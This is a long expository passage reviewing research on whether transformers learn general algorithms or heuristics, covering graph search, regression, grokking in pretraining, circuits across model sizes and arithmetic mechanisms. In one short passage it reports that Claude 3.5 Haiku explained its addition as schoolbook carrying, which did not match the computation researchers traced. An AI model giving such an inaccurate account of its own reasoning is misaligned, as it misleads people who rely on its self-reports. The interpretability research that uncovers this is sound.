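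### Searching a graph in one forward pass

Route-finding is more like search than division is, because the network has to work out which first step leads to the goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between numbered points (a directed graph), along with a start and a goal. The network had to name the next point on a route to the goal without writing out intermediate steps.

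Performance depended heavily on the training data. In graphs drawn at random, a network rarely has to look more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues built a "balanced" training set in which every look-ahead distance was equally common. They also added extra connections to make simple cues useless, such as the start being the only point with no incoming connections. A six-layer network trained on this set was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tried, with up to 41 points. Another network, trained only on distances up to 12, also handled distances of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

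To find out how the networks did this, the researchers altered attention weights and inputs one at a time and traced which operations affected the answer. They found an algorithm they call path merging. For each point in the graph, the network stores the set of points that can be reached from it. In each layer, attention copies in the set of a point at the edge of that set, and the network merges the two. For example, if two points are four steps apart and each one's set covers everything within four steps, merging the sets extends the first point's coverage to eight steps. The number of steps covered can therefore double with each layer, and the network does this for all the points at once.

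The method accounted for almost all the examples in the trained networks and did not appear in an untrained one. The merges were sometimes smaller than they could have been, probably because the networks had more layers than their training graphs required. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the network trained on shorter distances failed beyond 14.

Path merging counts as search in a fairly strong sense, since the network computes where the available steps lead before choosing one, and any reachable point can be the goal. It is still a method for one kind of problem, and the researchers trained new networks from scratch when they rewrote the connections as if–then sentences in English.

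### More parameters did not make search easier to learn

Saparov and colleagues next made the graphs larger while keeping the network at eight layers and a width of 16. They ran 14 random seeds for each graph size, with 236 million training examples per run. The share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) puts the success rate of these runs at under 20% for graphs of more than 40 points.

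They also fixed the graphs at 31 points and trained networks of widely varying sizes, with four seeds each. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no discernible relationship to how much training a network needed to get from the plateau to the full solution.

The difficulty remained when the network was allowed to write out intermediate steps. In one version, it learned to write out a depth-first search, which follows a route until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries the next branch. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, since each written step is simple, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. Larger networks needed fewer examples than small ones but used more computation in total, because each example required more.

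Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not produce robust search, although they allow that much larger networks might behave differently. Their narrow networks are a weak basis for predictions about systems thousands of times larger. But the experiment shows that training can fail to find an algorithm even when the network has enough layers to carry it out.

*Supervision Adulteration*, a later study, used closely related graphs and also found that fewer training runs succeed as graphs grow, but it attributes some of the difficulty to peculiarities of the task, so better training methods might still help. One method Saparov and colleagues suggest is a curriculum, in which training starts with easy problems. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a curriculum for step-by-step search on trees, which are graphs whose branches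 never rejoin. After training on trees one level deep, the network usually fails to back up once it has tried everything below an inner branching point. A second stage of training on two-level trees corrects this, and the network can then search deeper trees.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a similar result for directed graphs in general. With suitably chosen training data, a two-layer transformer can learn to write out a depth-first search and will do so on graphs it has not seen. They also prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead at each step of the search, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. But their learning result covers only the two-layer network, so deeper networks might not learn to look this far ahead in training.

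### Depth and data have to match

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain more precisely why training produces a heuristic. Their networks had to decide, for every pair of points in a graph, whether a path connects them. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 points was almost perfect on new random graphs, but it got almost none completely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten points.

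The network had learned to count connections. In a random graph, two points that each have many connections probably belong to the same large cluster, so predicting a path between them is usually right. The rule fails badly when the graph consists of two separate groups and every point connects to all the others in its group. Every point then has many connections, but no path leads from one group to the other.

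For a simplified transformer with L layers, Ye and colleagues prove that the exact algorithm works for distances up to 3^L, so two layers can handle 9 steps and three layers 27. Many random graphs contain distances too long for two layers. On those graphs, the exact algorithm gives wrong answers but counting connections often gives right ones, so training strengthens the heuristic. Removing these graphs from the training set allowed the same standard two-layer transformer to solve the separate chains. In experiments with the simplified model, a small number of such graphs did no harm.

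This suggests that a deeper network should have an advantage, because there would be fewer graphs it could not handle. No two points in a 20-point graph are more than 19 steps apart, well within the limit for three layers. Yet adding layers did not help when Ye and colleagues trained on the unrestricted random graphs. Their experiments with a single layer, which can reach 3 steps, suggest a possible reason. When the training graphs contained only distances of 2 or less, the network did not extend the method to 3. A deep network may likewise fail to learn the full procedure if its training graphs are too easy. If so, a larger network also needs harder training examples, and an experiment that changes only the size could miss the benefit.

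On some graphs, a network can determine exactly whether a path connects two points without searching for one. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) considers grids whose connections all run in fixed directions. A network that learns coordinates for the grid can answer by comparing two points' coordinates. If it did this perfectly, it would have a general algorithm for its grid, but someone who tested only its answers could easily conclude that it was searching.

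### Regression, where size did help

The clearest contrary case is *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022), which compared the predictions of transformers of different sizes with those of standard statistical methods. Each input was a set of examples generated by a hidden linear rule, followed by a new question for the network to answer with the same rule.

The shallowest networks behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, which makes one rough correction to an initial guess. Deeper ones were closer to ridge regression, which solves for the rule exactly but penalises large coefficients, and the deepest and widest were closer to ordinary least squares, which has no penalty. Suppose, for example, that the hidden rule is y = 3x and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6). One gradient step of size 0.1 from zero gives a coefficient of 1.5, ridge regression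 with a penalty of 1 gives 2.5, and least squares gives the correct value, 3. For x = 4, the predictions are 6, 10 and 12 respectively.

On this task, larger networks moved from a crude approximation to an exact procedure. But the comparison is based mainly on predictions, so a large network might match least squares without performing the same calculation. The task also supplied an unlimited number of new hidden rules, so the networks had nothing useful to memorise.

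In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a fixed number of hidden rules and tested them on new ones. With few rules, a network can store them all, work out which one best fits the examples it is given, and answer accordingly. This is the best possible strategy for the training inputs, but it fails on new rules. Up to about 64 rules, the transformers behaved very much like this. Above about 2,900, they departed from this strategy, even though it was still the best one for their training data. They could then solve new rules, and their learning curves looked like those of a network trained on unlimited rules. Training four times as long, for 2 million steps, gave similar curves.

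Later studies find the same switch in other settings. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) analyses it in a simplified transformer, using the ratio of training rules to coefficients per rule. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the switch occurs when this ratio reaches 1, that it persists when the training rules share a structure, and that it does not depend on which rules are used for testing. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the switch consistently across its settings, which include regression and predicting draws from urns.

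If the switch happens because the list of rules takes too much capacity to store, a larger network should be able to memorise for longer and should need more varied training before it generalises. That would match Song and Ye's results on division, where extra width also favoured memorisation. But variety is not enough by itself, since larger networks had no clear advantage even when Saparov and colleagues trained them on a practically unlimited supply of balanced graphs.

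### Comparing networks of different sizes

Networks can grow in at least two ways, by adding width, which gives them more storage, or by adding layers, which lets them do more steps in a forward pass. Song and Ye's findings are about width. They tried to repeat them at five depths, but could locate both the start of grokking and the crossing point in only 2 of 25 combinations of depth and prime. The proofs about graph reach are about layers, and widening a shallow network would not extend its reach as adding layers would.

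The effect of network size on generalisation speed can also depend on whether researchers count epochs or total computation. Among the narrower networks used for Song and Ye's generalisation law, doubling the number of parameters cuts the epochs needed to generalise by slightly more than half. But each epoch then takes roughly twice as much computation, so the total hardly changes.

Each of these networks also learned only one kind of task and could devote all its capacity to it. A language model has to divide its parameters among a huge number of tasks, some of which appear millions of times in its training text and others only rarely. It could have enough capacity to memorise one task but not another, so its size alone would not predict which method it uses for either.

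## Longer training in language models

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text. If longer training makes them replace heuristics with general algorithms, much of that change should happen during pretraining. The change is harder to detect than in modular arithmetic, and the studies that looked for it found something less clear-cut than a switch from one to the other.

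### How pretraining differs from small tasks

A language model is usually trained for about one pass through its data, so most passages appear only once, although some recur many times. The modular-addition networks were trained for thousands of passes, which gave weight decay time to replace their stored answers. After a single pass, a language model usually has no stored answer for weight decay to replace.

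Language data are also open-ended. Researchers can hold back part of an addition table for testing, but they cannot list every sentence that a grammar rule covers, or be sure that the training text contains nothing similar to a test question. Models are also pretrained to predict text, whereas researchers usually judge them by their answers to questions.

A language model learns many skills at different times. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a smooth overall loss curve can hide sudden improvements in particular skills, which appear only when researchers split the loss by type of example. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking is mostly limited to small algorithmic datasets, and that in large-scale training, performance on unseen data usually tracks performance on the training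 data closely. If language models do grok, it must happen in ways that overall averages don't show.

### Local grokking

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters, at ten evenly spaced checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). They took 10,000 passages of the model's training text from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

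They counted a passage as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value at every later checkpoint. They set the threshold so that 20 to 25% of the passages qualified before the end of training. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmark questions. The scores began to climb steadily only after the model had memorised a good number of passages, and that number was much higher for mathematics and code than for the other two areas.

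Li and colleagues then grouped the passages by when the model memorised them, and the test questions by when it began to answer them reliably. They paired each group of passages with a group of questions that had similar text. In the four mathematics pairs they present, the answers improved well after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later. They call this "local grokking", because each group of data shows a delayed improvement at its own time.

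"Memorised" has a weak meaning here. In their robustness checks on the chemistry text, Li and colleagues varied the loss threshold from 1.5 to 2.0. With natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and one with a loss of 1.5 about 22%. A model that had stored a passage word for word would have a loss near zero on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can settle before the model reaches it in training, and that earlier work might count this as generalisation. Many of the "memorised" passages may have been easy to predict from what the model had learned elsewhere.

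The rises in accuracy are also sharp partly because of how the questions are sorted. If researchers group questions by the checkpoint at which the answers become reliable, accuracy in each group has to rise around that checkpoint. The delay between the loss levelling off and accuracy rising is more informative, but the two measure different tasks. Predicting web pages about mathematics is easier than solving mathematical problems, and the same delay would appear if the harder skill simply took longer to learn, without any change of method.

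Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the extra training makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. They also object that Li and colleagues define grokking by training loss, without using held-out examples of the same task. The delay in OLMoE is therefore weak evidence of the process seen in modular addition, where the training and held-out examples test the same skill.

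### What the routing measures capture

Li and colleagues also looked for a change inside the model. Each layer of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts process each token. Li and colleagues ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing weight for a given passage, then kept the top ones until these accounted for 70% of the total. The resulting layer-by-layer list of experts is the passage's pathway.

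Li and colleagues define pathway distance as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of experts needed to turn one pathway into another. If two passages both use experts 3 and 1 in the first layer, but one uses expert 7 in the second layer and the other uses expert 5, one substitution makes the pathways match, so the distance is 1. Pathway consistency compares the experts that a single passage uses in consecutive layers. The router scores each expert using a list of numbers. Li and colleagues average these lists over the experts a passage uses in each layer, then measure how similar the averages are from one layer to the next. Their printed formula gives lower values for smoother pathways, but their reported correlations make sense only if higher values mean smoother pathways, so they seem to have reversed the sign between the two.

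Early in training, most passages took nearly the same pathway. The pathways then spread apart, but once the loss on a group of passages had levelled off, the pathways for that group grew more alike again. Across the four areas, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with pathway distance and 0.92 to 0.99 with consistency. Its correlation with training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79, but would have been strongly negative if training loss were a useful measure of progress.

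These correlations rest on fewer than ten checkpoints per area, because Li and colleagues used only those after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Over those checkpoints, accuracy rises as pathway distance falls, but any quantity that changes steadily in one direction, such as the number of training steps, would also correlate strongly with accuracy. The correlations alone therefore do not show that the change in routing caused the improvement. The measures may still be useful for monitoring a training run with little compute, as Li and colleagues propose.

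It also does not show that the model found a new algorithm. Related passages pass through more of the same parts of the model, but those parts could contain either a general procedure or a well-organised set of heuristics. Li and colleagues support their interpretation with a mathematical bound linking simpler routing to better generalisation. The proof covers a one-layer model whose router is fixed and whose experts stay close to their starting parameters ("lazy" training). Because the router is fixed, the proof does not cover the changes in routing that it is meant to explain.

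They also compared the pathways of mathematics passages with those of code passages, which bears directly on whether separate skills merge. Sharing increased among related texts, but the distance between mathematics and code rose and fell with no overall decline, giving no sign that the two were converging on a common route.

### A delay in learning grammar

Muckatira and colleagues ran a closer equivalent of the original grokking experiment. They trained small language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. At each checkpoint they tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "Paula references Robert", than to a nearly identical incorrect one, "Paula reference Robert".

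To create training and test sets, the researchers searched the training text for the phrase that carries the grammatical contrast, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference". They put a pair in the "exposed" group if either phrase appeared word for word, and in the "unexposed" group otherwise. For five types of grammatical construction, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on the exposed group first, usually 100 to 900 steps earlier, depending on the construction and the random seed. Random splits into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce these lags.

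They started with 67 sets of sentence pairs and excluded those that the models learned too early, that they never learned well, or that did not suit the method. Of the six that remained, one showed no lag. The random splits also leave another explanation open. Phrases that appear in web text probably contain more common words, which alone may make them easier. The unexposed group also does not contain unfamiliar grammar, because the models had presumably met the same rules in other sentences.

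Still, this experiment compares the same skill on both sides of the split, so it gives better evidence for a delay than OLMoE does. Its evidence about what changed inside the models is weaker. A few attention heads, which differed between constructions, attended more from the word being tested to the earlier word that determines its form. As the models improved, the internal differences between correct and incorrect sentences spread over more independent directions, so this measure gives no sign of a collapse into something simpler. Nanda and colleagues identified the procedure their model used for modular addition, but nobody has identified the one these models use for grammar.

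### Heuristics that stay in use

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked more closely at what happens to the old heuristics. They mainly studied BERT, an older language model with about 125 million parameters, which they trained further on sentence-pair tasks. In one task, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another. Word overlap is a good heuristic because a sentence often implies another that reuses its words, but it fails on trick pairs. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early in this further training, and its accuracy on trick pairs rose much later, which looks a lot like grokking.

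In 2023, Merrill and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between separate subnetworks within a network. A large subnetwork memorises, a small one generalises, and the network eventually switches to the small one. This explanation predicts that the two subnetworks share few parts, and that the smallest subnetwork able to match the whole network shrinks as the network generalises.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested both predictions by pruning the trained model, which means replacing the outputs of some of its parts with averages. An automatic procedure chose which parts to remove so that the remaining model's answers on ordinary pairs stayed close to the original's. They ran it from 12 random starting points. With half the parts removed, the 12 resulting subnetworks all stayed within about three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy on one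 type of trick pair ranged from 4% to 50%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still got about 75% of ordinary pairs right but almost none of the trick ones.

Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed on the trick pairs, and the same nine were present just before BERT began to generalise. At least four of them attend to words that appear in both sentences. The rest mostly attend to neighbouring words or to the symbol that separates the sentences. These are shallow features, so Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the "heuristic core". On a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, five of which were among the nine.

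If the better method had replaced the heuristics, removing the core should have left accuracy on trick pairs unchanged or improved it. For several heads, the reverse happened:

| Heads removed from the full BERT model | Ordinary pairs | Swapped subject and object | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
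| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| Three core heads from layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

In the last column, the second sentence is "The actor ran", which does not follow from the first. Removing a single core head cut accuracy on swapped sentences almost in half but barely affected ordinary pairs. Removing three cut that accuracy by 83 points, more than the 76-point sum of their separate effects. This suggests that heads outside the core use what the core heads compute. Detecting that "doctor" and "president" have changed places is easier once the model has identified that both words occur in both sentences.

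The size prediction also failed. The smallest subnetwork that matched the full model on ordinary pairs stayed about the same size throughout training. The smallest one that matched it on trick pairs grew sharply as BERT generalised. BERT seems to have added parts to the heuristics it already had.

The evidence mostly suggests that BERT builds on heuristics rather than replacing them. However, removing head 10 in layer 10 improved accuracy on the "if" sentences, so some core heads may favour the wrong answer. BERT improved its rules but fell well short of learning a general algorithm. It got only a third of the "if" pairs right and did worse on other types of trick pair. The overall result held for RoBERTa, a similar model, but was less clear for GPT-2, which generalised poorly. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with seven billion or more parameters may generalise differently.

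The contrast with modular addition may arise partly because the language models start with word overlap, which, unlike a table of memorised sums, remains useful on new examples.

### Tracking features and memories over a whole run

Since 2025, researchers have tracked how what open language models represent internally changes during pretraining. Many use sparse dictionaries, which break a model's activations into features. A feature is a pattern that often matches something recognisable, such as plural nouns. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints of the open models Pythia and OLMo. It found that detectors for particular words and word endings faded from use as detectors for more abstract grammatical patterns appeared, though some simple detectors, such as those for line breaks, lasted throughout. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracked features in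 two small Pythia models at seven checkpoints and found that most of the changes happened in the first 7% of training.

This looks like heuristics giving way to rules, but the tools used to analyze a model can affect the result. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted a dictionary to Pythia's output stage and classed 24.1% of its features as peaking early and then fading. The figure fell to 0.02% in a new dictionary fitted without the checkpoints before step 256, although the model was the same. A feature that fades in the dictionary is therefore not necessarily a method that the model has abandoned. This does not refute the grammar result, which concerns other checkpoints.

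*Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that memorisation and simple generalisation developed together in the one-billion-parameter Pythia, rather than general ability replacing memorised text after a long memorising stage. The paper counts a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, can reproduce the next 32 exactly. The loss on passages that the model would eventually memorise separated from the loss on comparison passages within the first 1,000 of about 143,000 training steps. By step 10,000, the model's first choice for the next token was right more than 80% of the time on the memorised passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time.

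Later training mostly maintained these memories. Updates from other text kept weakening the model's memory of frequently repeated passages, and each repetition restored it. Eichin and colleagues also stopped nearly all of the verbatim reproduction, with little effect on other text, by setting a tiny fraction of the finished model's parameters to zero. The model had kept its memorised passages alongside its general abilities.

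Large models can memorise much more of a text when they are trained on it repeatedly. *Democratizing AI* (2025) continued training several models on the same 200 documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of the documents. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had memorised about 5% after one pass, and 47% and 67% after six. A 405-billion-parameter model memorised more slowly than the 70-billion ones, which the researchers attributed to training settings unsuited to its size. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models given further pretraining on medical text generally reproduced more of it than the models they started from.

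Training on new data does not quickly remove memorized text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined a model that had been trained further on a different mixture of text. The share of its outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from the original collection fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. However, the extra training was just 1.5% of the original amount, and a third of the new mixture came from the old collection.

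These figures need a baseline, because a model can reproduce text that was not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, given the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) identified passages that a smaller OLMo model could complete at training step 90,000. A second model, trained without those passages, could still complete more than 60% of them.

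### What watching a training run can establish

Checkpoints can show the order of events in training, which rules out an explanation if a skill appears before its supposed cause. Pythia's early memorisation, for example, counts against the idea that memorising comes first and general grammar only much later. Checkpoints can also show whether heuristics are in place before a model improves, as the nine heads were in BERT. But ten checkpoints will miss any change that begins and ends between two of them, and a smooth curve could be the average of many sudden changes.

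In both modular addition and BERT, researchers had to intervene on the networks to establish what they compute, because order alone does not reveal it. Li and colleagues report no comparable test of OLMoE's routing.

Researchers also cannot use a single run to separate the effect of longer training from the effects of its particular data and random starting point. Biderman and colleagues note that even broad findings can change with the random seed, and that researchers often do not know whether a circuit found in one model exists at earlier checkpoints or in a model of another size. They recommend varying the training and predicting the result in advance. In experiments they cite, the complexity of the training sentences determined whether models learned the hierarchical rules of grammar or surface shortcuts. A model that keeps using a shortcut might need different data rather than more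 steps, and researchers would need a second training run to find out.

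## Circuits compared across language models of different sizes

Checkpoints show how one model changes as it trains. To study the effect of size, researchers have to find the circuits that models of different sizes use for the same task and compare those circuits. They have done this mainly for arithmetic and a few short language tasks.

### The same procedure with different parts

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compares circuits in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same dataset. The researchers looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints each, over about 300 billion tokens of training. They tested only the answers of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, because finding circuits in models that large would have taken too much computation.

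In one of the four tasks, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The other tasks were to match a pronoun to a name, match a verb to its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

To find a circuit, Tigges and colleagues paired each prompt with a corrupted version, for example one in which Mary gives the drink. For each connection between two components, they estimated how much worse the answer would be if that connection carried activations from the corrupted prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of connections with the largest estimated effects that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from the corrupted prompt.

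In the indirect-object circuit, some attention heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads pass this information to name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads separately lower the score of "John". This procedure doesn't depend on the particular names, so within its narrow task it resembles an algorithm more than a heuristic.

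Once the circuit had formed, the model kept using this procedure for the rest of training, even though individual heads started and stopped taking part in it. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady. The models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters all used much the same procedure, except that the smallest did not use one type of head that detects repeated words.

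Larger models used more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for the indirect-object and verb tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. These correlations rest on few data points because each model contributes only one average. A larger circuit may be more elaborate, or it may contain several heads that do the same thing, and counting components does not distinguish the two.

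Larger models did not reliably learn faster. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest models learned about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model.

These results count against the idea that each increase in size brings a new method. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and nearly all the models performed about equally well. If a 160-million-parameter model already has the procedure, comparing it with larger models can't show a switch to that procedure. They warn that results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer.

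### Arithmetic by many small votes

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in GPT-J (six billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In Llama3-8B, they found that three attention heads do much of the copying of the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, with one head for each. The same three heads do this for every operation. The team also patched the neurons of the middle and late layers one at a time, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's correct answers.

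Most of the rules matched to these neurons are of three types. Under a range rule, a neuron responds when an operand or the result lies in some interval. Under a remainder rule, it responds when a number leaves a certain remainder after division, and under a pattern rule, it responds to particular digits, such as a 5 in the tens place. Some rules are more unusual. For example, one subtraction neuron responds when the two operands are equal and raises the score of the answer 0.

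The subtraction 226 − 68 shows how such rules can combine. In this example, four rules each give one point to every candidate answer that fits them. The weights are invented, but the range rule in the first column comes from a real neuron in Llama3-8B, and the other rules are of types that Nikankin and colleagues found.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
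|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each rule allows many wrong answers, but only 158 satisfies all four. If the tens-digit neuron does not activate on this prompt, however, 158 ties with 168 and 178.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by disabling neurons. When they disabled all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It did not fall to zero because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. Accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. In a second test, they used only the operands and the correct result to predict which neurons would matter for each prompt. Disabling those neurons reduced accuracy far more than disabling the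 same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. The second test is more convincing because it checks whether the heuristics can be used to predict which neurons the model needs.

The labels are looser, since a neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60% of the prompts covered by the rule were among those that activated it most. The researchers tried ranges of several widths and remainders for eleven divisors, so a high matching rate is less surprising than it would be with a short list of rules fixed in advance.

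The 70-billion-parameter Llama used much the same method as the smaller one, relying on a few heads to fetch the numbers and a small share of neurons to promote candidate answers. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that its bag of heuristics is more developed, which would fit the strong effect of removing neurons from it. On operands up to 300, both Llama models got 97% of additions right. The larger one did better on multiplication (99% against 84%) and worse on division without remainders (73% against 92%). With nearly nine times as many parameters, it had better heuristics for some operations but still did not do exact arithmetic.

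Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The neurons in the final bag of heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons that would remain at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so they conclude that the heuristics did not replace an earlier method.

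However, Pythia is poorly suited to testing for a switch to a general algorithm because it never became good at arithmetic in this test. At the end of training, it got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It did better on division, at 75%, but half of those answers were zero. The study shows a model that is weak at arithmetic slowly acquiring rules, and a stronger model might develop differently.

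### Circles, digits and rough sizes

Other researchers have found more order in the same kind of model. In earlier work, researchers gave a GPT-2 model extra training on addition and found that its internal representations of numbers contained repeating waves, called Fourier features, that were critical for adding. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for these features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had this extra training.

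The paper describes each number a by nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle. The circle for T = 10 puts 7, 17 and 27 at the same point, so it encodes the last digit. The circle for T = 2 separates odd from even. Adding the straight line for a stretches a circle into a spiral, and the paper calls the whole shape a generalized helix.

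To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activations. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no useful effect.

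Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as small networks do in modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. The neuron blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves and set the other neurons to their averages, the model kept about three-quarters of the performance it had with the important neurons' real inputs.

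The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and they say the rotation method may be one of several in use. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia, which they attribute to Llama's different neuron design. The clearest traces of rotation therefore come from the two models that were less accurate at adding numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right and Pythia 77.2%, against 98% for Llama3.1-8B.

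In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Haiku splits addition differently. The researchers used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's neuron blocks with an easier-to-read imitation and traces the calculation through it. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses the stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

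This method needs no separate carrying step because the rough total already includes the carry. It works as long as the estimate is within five of the true sum. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by ten. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which does not match the calculation the researchers traced.

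The stored fact about 6 and 9 is more general than the name "lookup table" suggests. The same feature was active when Claude predicted an end time in a table of astronomical measurements and the publication year of a journal article in a list of references. The journal's volume number ended in 6, and the year before its founding ended in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

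Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found another division of labour, in which different neurons handle different columns of a three-digit sum. For each column, they selected neurons whose activity depended on the digits in that column. They then took the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 and inserted them while the model computed 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons handle only the last digit, the answer should become 573, and often it did. Similar tests on the tens and hundreds neurons also succeeded.

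### One mechanism or four

Most of these accounts can be true together. A number that is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8, so two of the rules in the table above together determine the last digit, as Claude's last-digit pathway does. The range rule gives a rough size. A neuron that takes input from the circle for T = 5 will look like a remainder rule when its activity is plotted against the operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

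To check part of this directly, Baeumel and colleagues plotted the activity of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each column in ten layers of Llama 3 8B. Many resembled the heuristic neurons described by Nikankin and colleagues, and these were usually in the group for the column they would help compute. For example, a neuron that responds to even results was among the units neurons, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was among the hundreds neurons. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be pieces of a digit-by-digit calculation, though they call this analysis small and preliminary.

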